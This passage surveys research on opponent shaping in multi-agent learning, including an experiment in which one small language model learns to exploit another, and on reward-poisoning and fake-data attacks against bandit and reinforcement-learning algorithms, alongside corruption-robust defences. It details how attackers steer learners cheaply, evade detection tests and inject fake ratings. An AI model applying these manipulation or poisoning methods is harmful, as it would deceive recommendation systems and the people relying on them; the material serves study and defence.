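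Other methods stay closer to standard training. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses Advantage Alignment, which changes how an agent scores its actions. The usual score is the action's *advantage*, or how much better it is than the agent's average choice. Advantage Alignment adds the other players' advantages, multiplied by a discounted sum of the agent's own past advantages. The agent then leans towards actions that are also good for the others when things have been going well for it, and towards actions that hurt them when things have been going badly. The method works with more than two players and with continuous choices such as amounts of money.

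### Language models and discovered rules

Garcia Segura and colleagues applied opponent shaping to language models in October 2025. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model. One was a naive learner that updated its weights after every 20-round game. The other, the *shaper*, updated only after a series of five games, and its prompt included a running count of past outcomes. The table gives average payoffs per round after training.

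| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Naive learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

An ordinary learner given a summary of past moves did not achieve these results, so the shaper's advantage did not come only from its extra information. But the victim's scores also show that it was a weak learner. It could have guaranteed itself at least 1 per round in the prisoner's dilemma by always defecting, and averaged 0 in matching pennies by tossing a coin. A learner with low regret could not keep losing like this. The experiment shows that a shaper can find and exploit the faults of a small model trained in the usual way, but it provides little evidence about learners with guaranteed low regret.

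*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) presents DUOS, a method that trains a network to serve as a player's learning rule. After each match, the network takes what happened to its own player as input and outputs a change to that player's policy. It has no access to the other side's policy, payoffs or learning rule. The researchers trained the network to maximise its player's total payoff over many matches against copies of itself, naive learners and fixed strategies.

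In the prisoner's dilemma, a naive learner facing DUOS at first cooperated in about half of the rounds. After 50 matches it cooperated in 92.9 per cent, while DUOS cooperated in 16.4 per cent. Lee and colleagues then replayed the matches with DUOS's final policy fixed from the start, and the naive learner cooperated in 14.1 per cent of rounds. So the final policy works only on a learner that DUOS has already led to cooperate, much as playing Bottom works only after a long run of Top. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that an agent can discover for itself a plan that changes over time.

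In the same study, Lee and colleagues ran tournaments between shaping methods. DUOS had the best average over five games, but its results varied. In Coin Game, where players move around a grid collecting coins, the trained rule was almost identical to an ordinary learning method and did no shaping. Lee and colleagues left out two other recent methods, including Advantage Alignment, because they could not reproduce the published results.

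### Shaping that produces cooperation

An agent that can steer other learners, called a shaper, may help both sides. In stag hunt, both players do best by hunting stag together, but each is safer hunting hare alone. Garcia Segura and colleagues found that 90 per cent of runs with two naive learners ended with both hunting hare. When one player was a shaper, both consistently ended up hunting stag. The result was similar in the prisoner's dilemma when they changed the shaper's payoffs so that it earned most from mutual cooperation. The naive learner then earned 2.86 per round, compared with 1 when it faced another naive learner.

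Selfish agents can also push each other into cooperating. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents that work out what kind of player they are facing and adapt during the game, without changing their weights. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against randomly generated fixed policies. The agents came to cooperate, and the researchers traced how this happened in three steps.

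1. Playing against many different policies taught an agent to find a good response within a single game.
2. This made the agent open to *extortion*. A new agent, trained only against it, learned to play so that the first agent's best response was to cooperate even though the new agent took the larger share.
3. When two such extortionists played each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and further training reinforced the change.

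When the researchers told the agents who they were facing, or left out the fixed policies, the agents ended up defecting. Weis and colleagues explain that these agents had no need to adapt during the game, so opponents could not extort them. Cooperation in this setting therefore depended partly on the agents being open to steering.

Two agents that have learned to exploit others may also do badly together. In the game of chicken, both players lose if neither gives way. Lee and colleagues found that when SHAPER and M-FOS, which had trained only against naive learners, played copies of themselves, they kept driving straight and had the lowest scores of all. In the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS, which had spent 40 per cent of its training against itself, reached mutual cooperation in 99.8 per cent of the final rounds.

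### Learners that suspect nothing

None of the algorithms that people and agents steered in these experiments allowed for being misled, and none guaranteed low swap regret in games with more than two actions. The defence with the best theoretical support therefore remains untested against opponents who have to find their own plan. The games were also short and simple. The market game lasted 40 rounds, a DUOS tournament match-up lasted 1,000, and most of the software agents had only two moves. A longer game would give an opponent more time to experiment, but would also give the learner more time to detect a pattern.

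Lee and colleagues came closest to training a wary learner. They repeatedly trained new opponents to exploit the current version of DUOS, then trained DUOS against them. In matching pennies, this reduced DUOS's exploitability from 0.376 to 0.144, where 0 means no opponent can exploit it.

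## How little tampering makes a bandit algorithm settle on the wrong arm?

Unlike an opponent in a game, an attacker who falsifies rewards has to worry only about how much it changes them. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) showed that, against two standard bandit algorithms, the attacker's total change grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, while the learner's loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

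### Seeing the arm, then changing the reward

In a *stochastic* bandit problem, each arm's rewards are independent draws from a fixed distribution whose mean the learner doesn't know. Jun and colleagues add an attacker between the arms and the learner. Each round has four steps.

1. The learner picks an arm.
2. The arm generates a reward.
3. The attacker sees the arm and the reward, and may change the reward.
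4. The learner receives the changed reward and takes it to be honest.

The attacker wants the learner to settle on a *target arm* that is not the best one. The *attack cost* is the sum of the absolute values of the changes. An attack succeeds if, as the number of rounds $T$ grows, the share of rounds in which the learner picks the target arm approaches one and the attack cost per round approaches zero.

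This kind of access is plausible in large systems, where separate programs pick the arm, collect the reward and update the algorithm. An attacker who gets into the connections between these programs could make a news site promote a chosen article or a clinical trial favour an inferior treatment.

The attacker could raise the target arm's rewards or lower those of the other arms. Lowering the others takes less tampering, because it is needed only when the learner picks one of them, and the attack itself makes that rare. Raising the target arm's rewards requires tampering every time the learner picks that arm, which is nearly always if the attack works.

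### Why the cost is only logarithmic

In the earlier example, arm A has an average reward of 0.8 and arm B has 0.5. Here the attacker's target is B. The learner uses *epsilon-greedy*, which usually picks the arm with the highest average reward so far but sometimes picks one at random. A standard schedule for two arms explores with probability $2/t$ in round $t$, so the learner tries A at random with probability $1/t$.

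Suppose first that the attacker knows both means and subtracts 0.4 from every reward from A. A's mean reward now appears to be 0.4, which is lower than B's, so the learner pulls A only when it explores. Including one pull at the start, the expected number of pulls of A is about $1 + 1/3 + 1/4 + \cdots + 1/T \approx \ln T$.

| Rounds | Expected pulls of A | Attack cost | Learner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
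| 1,000 | 7 | 2.8 | 298 |
| 10,000 | 9 | 3.7 | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 14 | 5.6 | 300,000 |

The attack needs so little tampering because the learner rarely explores. A learner that explored in a constant 1 per cent of rounds would pull A about 5,000 times in a million rounds, and the attacker would have to change the reward by 0.4 each time. But that learner would also waste thousands of rounds when nobody was attacking it.

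A real attacker wouldn't know the means, but it sees the honest rewards and can estimate them. In the attack on epsilon-greedy by Jun and colleagues, whenever the learner pulls another arm $i$, the attacker subtracts just enough to satisfy

$$\hat\mu_i \le \hat\mu_{\text{target}} - 2\beta(N_{\text{target}}), \qquad \beta(N) = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{N}\ln\frac{\pi^2 k N^2}{3\delta}}.$$

Here $\hat\mu$ is an arm's average reward as the learner sees it, $N$ is the number of times the learner has pulled the arm, $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, $k$ is the number of arms and $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of failure. $\beta(N)$ is how far an average of $N$ rewards might plausibly be from the true mean. Subtracting it twice keeps the target arm ahead even if its average later drops. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the safety margin $2\beta(N)$ in the example is 0.62 after one pull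 of B, 0.11 after 100 and 0.014 after 10,000.

In a simulation with two arms whose means differed by 0.1, this attack made epsilon-greedy pick the worse arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds. Without the attack, it picked that arm six times.

### The same attack on UCB

*UCB* (for "upper confidence bound") explores without randomness. It adds a bonus to each arm's average and picks the arm with the highest total,

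$$\hat\mu_i + 3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_i}}.$$

The bonus is large for arms that UCB has seldom tried, so it keeps returning to neglected arms. The attacker therefore lowers the other arms by a further margin $m$. UCB then pulls arm $i$ again only if the arm's bonus exceeds $m$, which means that

$$N_i < \frac{9\sigma^2 \ln t}{m^2}.$$

For each pull, the attacker changes the reward by roughly the true gap between the arms plus $m$, so the total change is again of order $\log T$. In the example with $m = 0.1$, the theorem by Jun and colleagues implies that UCB pulls A at most 126 times in a million rounds and that the attacker's changes total at most about 75, while the learner still loses about 300,000 in reward. In their simulations, the attacker made large changes near the beginning and small ones afterwards, because UCB avoided an arm for a long time once its average had fallen.

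An attacker who knows how long the game will last can succeed with even less tampering. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) describes an attack that needs one false reward per arm. The attacker reports a first reward so low that the arm's bonus can't make up for it before the game ends. In the example, reporting about −1.2 instead of 0.8 the first time the learner pulls A would very probably keep UCB from pulling A again for a million rounds. The total change to the rewards is then about 2.

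If the attacker doesn't know when the game will end, it can lower the arm's average a little further after each pull. With the growth rate that Zuo (2024) uses in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses*, UCB pulls A at most 14 times in a million rounds. Either way, the total tampering grows only like $\sqrt{\log T}$, and Zuo proves that no attack on UCB can do fundamentally better. Epsilon-greedy requires tampering of at least order $\log T$, because the attacker can't stop its random exploration. Zuo extends the analysis to Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible mean for each arm and picks the highest, and finds that attacking it takes about as little tampering as attacking UCB.

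### Attacking an unfamiliar learner

These attacks are tailored to particular algorithms, but the one in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) is not. Whenever the learner pulls another arm, the attacker estimates how much better that arm is than the target, adds an allowance for error and subtracts the result from the reward. This makes the target arm the best one under the altered rewards, so a learner whose regret is of order $\log T$ on every stochastic problem must soon concentrate on it. The attack cost is also of order $\log T$, though in simulations against UCB it was much higher than that of the tailored attack.

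Liu and Shroff conclude that no good bandit algorithm can withstand such attacks, but their theorem supports this only for learners with logarithmic regret and attackers who can change rewards by any amount. Some algorithms, such as those in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* by Wang, Liu and colleagues, tolerate limited tampering, but their regret bounds grow with the corruption budget.

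EXP3 is no safer, because its guarantee covers false losses as well as true ones. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) uses this guarantee to attack any algorithm whose regret is at most of order $T^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between 1/2 and 1. The attacker needs to know only $\alpha$, and its false losses must lie between 0 and 1, like the true ones.

In the easy case, the target arm's loss always stays at least $\rho$ below the maximum. The attacker leaves that loss alone and reports a loss of 1 whenever the learner picks another arm. Every such choice adds at least $\rho$ to the learner's regret, so the learner can make at most about $T^\alpha/\rho$ of them, and the attack cost has the same limit. Ma and Zhou prove that no attack designed to work on all such algorithms can have an attack cost below order $T^\alpha$.

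If the target arm's own loss may be as high as 1, the attacker must lower it as well. In round $t$, the attacker reports a loss of at most $1 - t^{-(1-\alpha)/2}$ for that arm, so the reduction needed shrinks over time. The total tampering is of order $T^{(1+\alpha)/2}$, or $T^{3/4}$ against EXP3. The lower bound doesn't match in this case, and it is an open problem whether an attack could succeed with less tampering.

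In simulations of a million rounds, when the target arm had a loss of 0.5 and the other arm a loss of 0, the attack made EXP3 pick the target in 98.5 per cent of rounds, up from 1.5 per cent. To do this, it changed the losses by a total of about 14,500. When the target's loss was 1, EXP3 still picked it in 92.4 per cent of rounds, but the total change rose to 114,000. Attacking EXP3 takes far more tampering than attacking UCB, because EXP3 keeps trying other arms much more often.

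Ma and Zhou also attacked a version of EXP3 designed to tolerate tampering. In the harder problem, it picked the target arm in 89.7 per cent of rounds when set to tolerate a little tampering, and in 50.7 per cent when set to tolerate a great deal. In the second case, the attacker changed the losses by an average of 0.51 per round, so the defence at least forced the attacker to tamper heavily.

Low regret can also be the wrong goal for a defence. If two products attract equally many clicks, a shop loses no clicks by always showing the first, so an attacker can promote that product without causing any regret. A defence that guarantees only low regret doesn't protect the seller of the second product.

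### When actions change the situation

Ma and Zhou's attacker can set its rule for false losses before the first round and never needs to react to what the learner has learned. A fixed rule can therefore achieve the best possible rate in a bandit problem. Reinforcement learning is different because the learner's actions also change the state, as in a Markov game.

In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Zhang, Ma, Singla and Zhu compared two kinds of attacker. A non-adaptive attacker changes each reward based only on the current state, the action and the next state. An adaptive attacker also uses what the learner has learned so far. They proved that, under mild conditions, an adaptive attacker can teach the learner a chosen policy in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the number of states, while a non-adaptive attacker needs exponentially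 many.

A row of ten states shows why. Suppose the attacker wants the learner to turn back towards the start in every state. If it rewards turning back everywhere from the beginning, the learner soon does so in the first state. After that, the learner reaches the tenth state only if it explores forwards nine times in a row. If each forward step has a probability of 5 per cent, that happens about once in 500 billion attempts. An adaptive attacker avoids this delay by first rewarding forward moves. Once the learner reaches the far end, the attacker teaches it to turn back there, then does the same in each earlier state, working towards the start.

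### Targets that no cheap attack can reach

In the bandits above, the attacker can lower one arm's average without affecting any other. In a *linear bandit*, each arm has a list of features $x$ and an expected reward of $x^\top\theta$. The learner estimates the same unknown weights $\theta$ for all arms, so a false reward for one arm also changes the estimates for others.

*When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (Wang, Xu and Wang, 2021) gives an example with three arms and true weights $\theta = (1, 1)$.

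| Arm | Features | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (target) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | 3 |
| 3 | (−1, 2) | 1 |

Suppose an attacker could make the learner pick arm 1 almost always with little tampering. Nearly all of the learner's data would then be unaltered rewards from arm 1, so it would correctly estimate the second weight as 1. Whatever value $a$ it assigned to the first weight, its estimated rewards would be $2 + a$ for arm 2 and $2 - a$ for arm 3. At least one of these is 2 or more, which is higher than arm 1's reward of 1. The learner would therefore switch, which contradicts the assumption. Without arm 3, the attack would be easy, because false rewards matching the weights $(-2, 1)$ make arm 2's reward appear to be 0 and leave arm 1's at 1.

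Wang and colleagues prove that this reasoning gives the exact condition. A cheap attack exists against every no-regret learner if and only if some false weights $\tilde\theta$, within the size limit the model sets for weights, satisfy

$$\tilde x^\top\tilde\theta = \tilde x^\top\theta \quad\text{and}\quad x_a^\top\tilde\theta < \tilde x^\top\theta \;\text{ for every other arm } a,$$

where $\tilde x$ is the target arm's list of features. When no such weights exist, even LinUCB, the standard version of UCB for this problem, resists every attack whose cost per round vanishes. The protection comes from the arrangement of the arms, so a designer can't count on having it. In ordinary bandits, where arms share no features, the condition always holds.

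### Attacks that must go unnoticed

A reward of −1.2 from an arm that normally returns 0.8 would look suspicious. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) gives the learner a simple statistical test for detecting tampering. After each pull, the learner computes an interval extending $\beta(N)$ on either side of the arm's current average. Without tampering, all the intervals for an arm should contain its true mean, so the learner raises an alarm if they have no point in common. The probability that it ever raises a false alarm is at most $\delta$.

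The attack on UCB by Jun and colleagues leaves each arm's first reward unchanged and then lowers the average, so the early and late intervals do not overlap. In simulations with 10 and 30 arms, the test detected the attack with high probability.

A more careful attacker can lower the rewards of most arms from the first pull, which keeps each arm's record consistent. But in the stealthy attack that Wang and colleagues propose, the attacker leaves the learner's first reward unaltered. If that reward exceeds the target arm's mean by more than $\beta(1)$, no undetected attack on UCB or epsilon-greedy is likely to succeed in a long game. Otherwise, the stealthy attack probably works with total tampering of order $\log T$. In the two-arm example, $\beta(1)$ is 0.31. If the learner pulls A first, the attacker needs A's first reward to be below 0.81, and the chance of that is only slightly better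 than even.

The test doesn't protect every learner. Wang and colleagues construct a bandit algorithm with low regret that an attacker can almost always steer without being detected. They also leave open what a learner should do after the test signals an attack.

### Adding fake records

Someone who wants to promote a restaurant can't change real customers' ratings, but can open accounts and post fake ones. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of attack. The attacker adds false records, each naming an arm and a reward, without changing the genuine ones. Each false reward must lie in the valid range, such as one to five stars. But the attacker may submit a record for any arm, including one the learner hasn't just picked.

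The number of fakes follows from simple averaging. To bring an arm with $N$ genuine rewards and average $\hat\mu$ down to a level $\ell$, using fakes at the lowest possible reward $r_{\min}$, the attacker needs

$$n \ge N\,\frac{\hat\mu - \ell}{\ell - r_{\min}}.$$

If an arm has 100 genuine rewards averaging 0.8 and the lowest possible reward is 0, an attacker must add 100 fake rewards of 0 to lower the average to 0.4, and 1,500 to lower it to 0.05. The attack therefore takes few fake rewards unless the target arm's average is close to the lowest possible reward.

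Each fake record also adds to the arm's count, which shrinks UCB's bonus. Zeng and colleagues show that once an arm has $N$ records and its average is far enough below the target's, UCB very probably won't try it again before round $e^{N\delta_0^2}$, where $\delta_0$ sets the size of the gap. With $\delta_0 = 0.2$, about 346 records are enough to exclude an arm for a million rounds. Because UCB takes so long to return to the arm, the attacker can also add the fake records in small batches with pauses, in case a sudden burst of bad ratings would trigger a filter. The total number of fake records still grows only like $\log T$.

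The researchers tested the attack on ten films from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, with the least popular film as the target. The attacker could add at most ten fake ratings per film at a time. Over a million rounds, UCB picked the target 99.68 per cent of the time, compared with 0.02 per cent when the same fakes were added at random times. Fakes hardly move a film's average once it has thousands of genuine ratings, so an attacker with few fakes has to add them early.

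### Poisoning the log before the learner starts

Many bandit algorithms start from a log of past interactions. Liu and Shroff studied an attacker who alters the stored rewards before an update, such as a news site's nightly one. In all 1,000 of their simulated attacks on each of three algorithms, small changes to the log made the learner choose the target arm next with high probability. An attacker who then loses access faces a harder problem, because honest rewards keep arriving and dilute the false ones.

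*Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, October 2026) works out how to make such an attack last. The attacker adds fake records to the log before the learner goes into use and can do nothing afterwards. The size of the attack is the number of fake records. If the target arm's reward is close to the lowest possible, faking bad ratings for the other arms isn't enough, so the attacker must also fake good ratings for the target.

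Suppose the attacker wants the target's average to stay $\rho$ above the bottom of a scale of length $R$ until the end of the game. Since up to $T$ honest bad ratings will dilute the fakes, this takes about $T\rho/R$ good ones. Keeping the other $k-1$ arms below that level takes about $9\sigma^2(k-1)(\ln T)/\rho^2$ bad ones. A larger $\rho$ raises the first number and lowers the second. The sum

$$\frac{T\rho}{R} + \frac{9\sigma^2(k-1)\ln T}{\rho^2}$$

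is smallest when the first term is exactly twice the second. The cheapest attack therefore spends two thirds of its fakes on praising the target and one third on disparaging all its rivals. Zeng and colleagues prove that every attack of nearly minimal cost that makes UCB choose the target in nearly every round must divide its effort this way.

The number of fake records is of order $T^{2/3}(k\log T)^{1/3}$, which is small compared with $T$ only when $T$ is very large. With ten arms, a million rounds, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $R = 1$, the formula gives about 124,000 fake records, or roughly one in eight. If the target is clearly better than the worst possible arm, the number falls to order $k\log T$.

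The emphasis on praise fits what sellers do. Zeng and colleagues cite a study of Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups and refunded their purchases in return for five-star reviews.

The experiment again used MovieLens and targeted the film with the lowest nonzero share of good ratings, 11 out of 669. After the attack, UCB picked that film in every round of every run. A simpler attack only suppressed rival films and could continue while the learner was in use, but UCB still picked other films in nearly half of the one million rounds.

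Both MovieLens experiments used real ratings only to set each film's average and simulated the individual rewards. Jun and colleagues, Liu and Shroff, Ma and Zhou, and the 2024 detection study used invented rewards throughout. None of these studies attacked a running service, where filters might remove fake accounts and users' tastes might change. The attack on logged data also assumes that the learner trusts every record and starts with only a few honest ones per arm. A larger honest log would make the averages harder to shift, but it would also make UCB explore less. Nobody has worked out which effect matters more.

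## What can a bandit algorithm guarantee when rewards are corrupted?

The attack on epsilon-greedy changed rewards by a total of 5.6 over a million rounds, and the learner lost 300,000 in reward. Researchers working on defences study how much of this damage a better algorithm could avoid. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, set up the problem in the form that later work has mostly followed. An attacker may change the rewards in a stochastic bandit problem by a total of at most $C$, the *corruption budget*, over the whole run. A good defence should do about as well as an ordinary algorithm when $C = 0$, and its regret should grow slowly as $C$ increases.

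Regret must grow at least in proportion to the total corruption $C$. Suppose one arm always pays 1, the other always pays 0, and the attacker makes them look identical for the first $C$ rounds. The learner can only guess during those rounds, so it loses about $C/2$. The remaining question is how close to $C$ an algorithm can get, and under what assumptions.

### Slower copies that see less corruption

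Lykouris and colleagues start from an algorithm that pulls all the remaining arms in turn and permanently drops any arm whose average reward has fallen clearly behind. An attacker can make it drop the best arm by corrupting about $\log T$ early rounds out of $T$. If the corruption totals at most $C$, it can shift an average of $N$ rewards by at most $C/N$, so the learner can protect the best arm by adding $C/N$ to its margin of error. But it must then know $C$, and it learns more slowly even if nobody attacks.

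To avoid this, Lykouris and colleagues run about $\log_2 T$ copies of the algorithm, or 20 copies for a million rounds. In each round, the learner picks copy $\ell$ with probability $2^{-\ell}$, and only that copy chooses an arm and records the reward. The attacker has to commit to its changes before the learner picks a copy. Copy 10 acts about once in 1,024 rounds, so an attacker with a budget of 1,000 gets only about one unit of corruption into that copy's records, which stay almost clean.

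The faster copies finish sooner but may be wrong. Whenever a copy drops an arm, all faster copies must drop it too, so the slow copies gradually correct the fast ones. A copy that acts once in $C$ rounds needs about $C$ times as many rounds to identify a bad arm, and the faster copies may keep playing that arm until then. With $k$ arms, each worse arm adds regret of order $kC/\Delta$, ignoring logarithms, where $\Delta$ is the gap between its mean reward and the best arm's.

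Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, removed the division by $\Delta$. Their algorithm, BARBAR, never drops an arm. It works in epochs, each about four times as long as the last, and pulls an arm with an estimated gap of $\Delta$ about $1/\Delta^2$ times per epoch. The pulls are in random order, so an arm that fills 1 per cent of an epoch receives only about 1 per cent of the corruption aimed at it. Its average therefore stays roughly right even if the learner rarely pulls it. Each epoch also uses only the previous epoch's rewards, so the effect of an attack fades.

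BARBAR's regret is of order $kC + S$, up to logarithms, where

$$S = \sum_i \frac{\ln T}{\Delta_i}$$

adds up the worse arms and is roughly what a good algorithm loses on clean data. The factor $k$ is real for this algorithm. If the attacker makes the best arm pay nothing for one whole epoch, all the arms look equally good, and BARBAR explores every one of them at length in the next epoch. With ten arms and a budget of 1,000, that costs about 9,000.

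### Which rewards count?

Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, present a learner whose bound seems too good to be true. The algorithm resembles EXP3, but it turns estimated losses into probabilities by an inverse square instead of an exponential:

$$w_i = \frac{4}{\eta^2\,(L_i - x)^2}, \qquad \eta = \frac{2}{\sqrt t}.$$

Here $L_i$ is the estimated total loss of arm $i$, and $x$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. After $t$ clean rounds, a worse arm's estimated loss exceeds the best arm's by about $\Delta t$, so the learner picks it with probability about $1/(\Delta^2 t)$. Over the whole game, that adds up to about $(\ln T)/\Delta^2$ pulls, which is the right amount of exploration for logarithmic regret. If an adversary chooses the losses throughout, the regret is still at most $4\sqrt{kT}+1$, and the learner doesn't need to know which case it faces.

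Zimmert and Seldin's bound under corruption is of order $S + \sqrt{SC}$. With two arms, a gap of 0.3 and a million rounds, $S$ is about 46. For $C = 10{,}000$, the formula gives about 720, far below the 5,000 that a learner must lose when the attacker hides the better arm.

The two figures measure different things, because Zimmert and Seldin count regret on the *altered* losses. Let $P$ be the regret on the true losses. They show that the regret on the altered losses is at most about $\sqrt{SP}$. Tampering changes the comparison with the best arm by at most $2C$, so $P$ is at most the regret on the altered losses plus $2C$. Combining the two inequalities gives $S + \sqrt{SC}$ for the altered losses, but the weaker bound $S + C$ for the true ones. The bound for the true losses is still better than BARBAR's $kC$, but Zimmert and Seldin's proof requires a single best arm and bounds the average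 regret, while BARBAR's bound holds with high probability.

Sometimes the altered rewards are the ones that matter. Lykouris and colleagues mention a restaurant whose customers really do have a worse evening because of building work next door. For fake clicks and reviews, Gupta and colleagues argue that only the honest rewards should count. They also explain that EXP3's $\sqrt T$ guarantee, which holds for any amount of corruption, doesn't contradict the lower bound because the guarantee counts falsified rewards too. If the attacker swaps the rewards of a good and a bad arm in half the rounds, EXP3 loses heavily in the honest rounds and appears to gain as much in the falsified ones.

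### Before or after the learner picks an arm

These three guarantees assume that the attacker changes rewards before the learner draws its arm. The budget must then cover the largest change to any arm in each round, whether or not the learner pulls that arm. The attack on epsilon-greedy needed little total corruption because the attacker saw each choice first and had to act only about 14 times. An attacker who had to commit in advance would need to subtract 0.4 in all million rounds, for a total of 400,000. This difference in timing is why BARBAR's guarantee is consistent with attacks that need only logarithmic total corruption. The protection depends on the learner's randomness, so it doesn't extend to a deterministic algorithm such as UCB.

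In *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, Wang and colleagues prove that every algorithm must have regret of order $kC$ against the attacker who sees the arm. Suppose one of ten arms gives a reward of 0.1 and the others give nothing, and the attacker reports 0 whenever the learner pulls the good arm. A budget of 100 hides that arm for 1,000 pulls. A learner that tests one arm at a time has to pull each of them more than 1,000 times, and on average it tests four or five wrong arms first, losing about 450. If the attacker had to commit in advance, the same budget would last for 1,000 rounds in total, and the learner could lose at most 100.

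The table collects the bounds for ordinary bandits, ignoring constants and some logarithms.

| Algorithm | When the attacker acts | Does the learner know $C$? | Rewards counted | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layered copies (Lykouris and colleagues) | Before the draw | No | Either kind | $S + kC\sum_i 1/\Delta_i$ |
| BARBAR (Gupta and colleagues) | Before | No | True | $S + kC$ |
| Tsallis-INF (Zimmert and Seldin) | Before | No | Altered, on average, one best arm | $S + \sqrt{SC}$ |
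| Elimination with a wider margin (Wang and colleagues) | After | Yes | True | $S + kC$ |
| Elimination in phases (Wang and colleagues) | After | No | True | $\sqrt{kT} + kC^2$ |
| Lower limit for any algorithm (Gupta and colleagues) | Before | Even if it does | True | $C$ |
| Lower limit for any algorithm (Wang and colleagues) | After | Even if it does | True | $kC$ |

When the corruption budget $C$ is unknown, the phased algorithm allows for corruption of about $\sqrt T/k$ in its first phase, then halves that allowance and doubles the phase length with each new phase. Once the allowance falls below the actual corruption, the algorithm may drop the best arm, but it still keeps one that is nearly as good. The resulting loss is at most of order $kC^2$.

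### Low regret on clean data makes a learner fragile

A learner can't have both very low regret on clean data and high tolerance of corruption when the attacker sees the chosen arm. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact statement for linear bandits with $d$ features. If a learner's expected regret over $T$ rounds is at most $R$ on every uncorrupted problem, then on some problem a corruption budget of order $R/d$ is enough to make its expected regret grow in proportion to $T$. For ordinary bandits, Wang and colleagues state a similar result with a budget of order $R$.

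The reasoning is the same as for Liu and Shroff's attack. If the attacker subtracts 0.6 from every reward from arm A, whose mean is 0.8, then arm B, with a mean of 0.5, seems better by 0.3. The learner's regret on the altered rewards is at most $R$, so it pulls A at most $R/0.3$ times on average. The attacker's changes therefore total at most $0.6 \times R/0.3 = 2R$ on average, and the learner pulls the worse arm in nearly every round.

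This is consistent with the attacks that succeed against UCB with little corruption, since UCB's regret on clean data is only of order $\log T$. *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* (2026) instead analyses a regularised version of EXP3, with the aim of keeping statistical inference valid when some of the feedback is false.

Allowing more regret on clean data can let a learner tolerate more corruption. Wang and colleagues also run several copies of an elimination algorithm, each tuned to a different corruption budget, with another algorithm choosing among them. One version has a regret bound of order $\sqrt{kC}\,T^{2/3}$. Ignoring constants and $k$, over a million rounds its regret on clean data may reach 10,000, compared with 1,000 for the phased algorithm, but its bound remains meaningful up to a budget of about 10,000 rather than about 1,000.

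### What insurance costs

The price is easiest to see for elimination with a wider margin. The learner pulls A and B alternately for up to a million rounds. After $N$ pulls of each, it drops the arm with the lower average if the difference exceeds

$$2\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2kT/\delta)}{N}} + \frac{C_{\text{in}}}{N}\right),$$

where $C_{\text{in}}$ is the amount of corruption it allows for and $\delta = 0.05$ is the acceptable chance of failure. The table treats each arm's honest average as equal to its mean. The attacker in the last column reports a reward of 0 whenever the learner pulls A.

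| Corruption allowed for, $C_{\text{in}}$ | Learner's loss if nobody attacks | Total tampering needed to get A dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 240 | 230 |
| 100 | 570 | 730 |
| 1,000 | 2,800 | 4,200 |
| 10,000 | 22,300 | 34,900 |

Without protection against corrupted rewards, the learner loses 240 on clean data, but an attacker can raise that loss to nearly 300,000 with about 240 units of tampering. Protection against 1,000 units multiplies the loss on clean data by twelve. With protection against 100,000 units, the learner is still alternating between options when the game ends and has lost 150,000, as much as if it had tossed a coin in every round.

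Protecting against 1,000 units of corruption does not always increase regret. If the arms differed by only 0.005, a million rounds would be too few for the learner to rule out either one, so it would lose 2,500 with or without the protection. He et al. use this fact when the adversary's budget is unknown. Their learner already has regret of order $d\sqrt T$ on the hardest uncorrupted problems, so it can protect against up to $\sqrt T$ units of corruption without a worse guarantee, but it has no protection beyond that amount.

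Lykouris and colleagues' layered algorithm has losses on clean data that are only a logarithmic factor higher than UCB's, and its losses grow beyond that only when an attack occurs. This guarantee is possible because the attacker must corrupt each round's rewards before seeing the algorithm's random choice for that round.

### Linear bandits

In linear bandits, eliminating bad arms doesn't work well when the available actions change from round to round, as they do when a site chooses articles for different visitors. *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) points out that most earlier defences relied on elimination and so don't extend to this setting.

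He et al. keep all the actions but give some rewards less weight. Their algorithm computes its uncertainty $u$ about the action it has just taken. If $u$ is above a threshold $\alpha$, the reward gets a weight of $\alpha/u$ instead of 1. A false reward has the most influence where the learner knows least, and this rule limits the influence of each unit of corruption to $\alpha$. When the learner knows $C$, its regret is of order $d\sqrt T + dC$. The 2021 paper's bound for a known budget was of order $d\sqrt T + dC\sqrt T$. Ignoring logarithms, with ten features, a budget of 100 and a million rounds, the newer bound is about 11,000, while the older one exceeds a million and so guarantees nothing.

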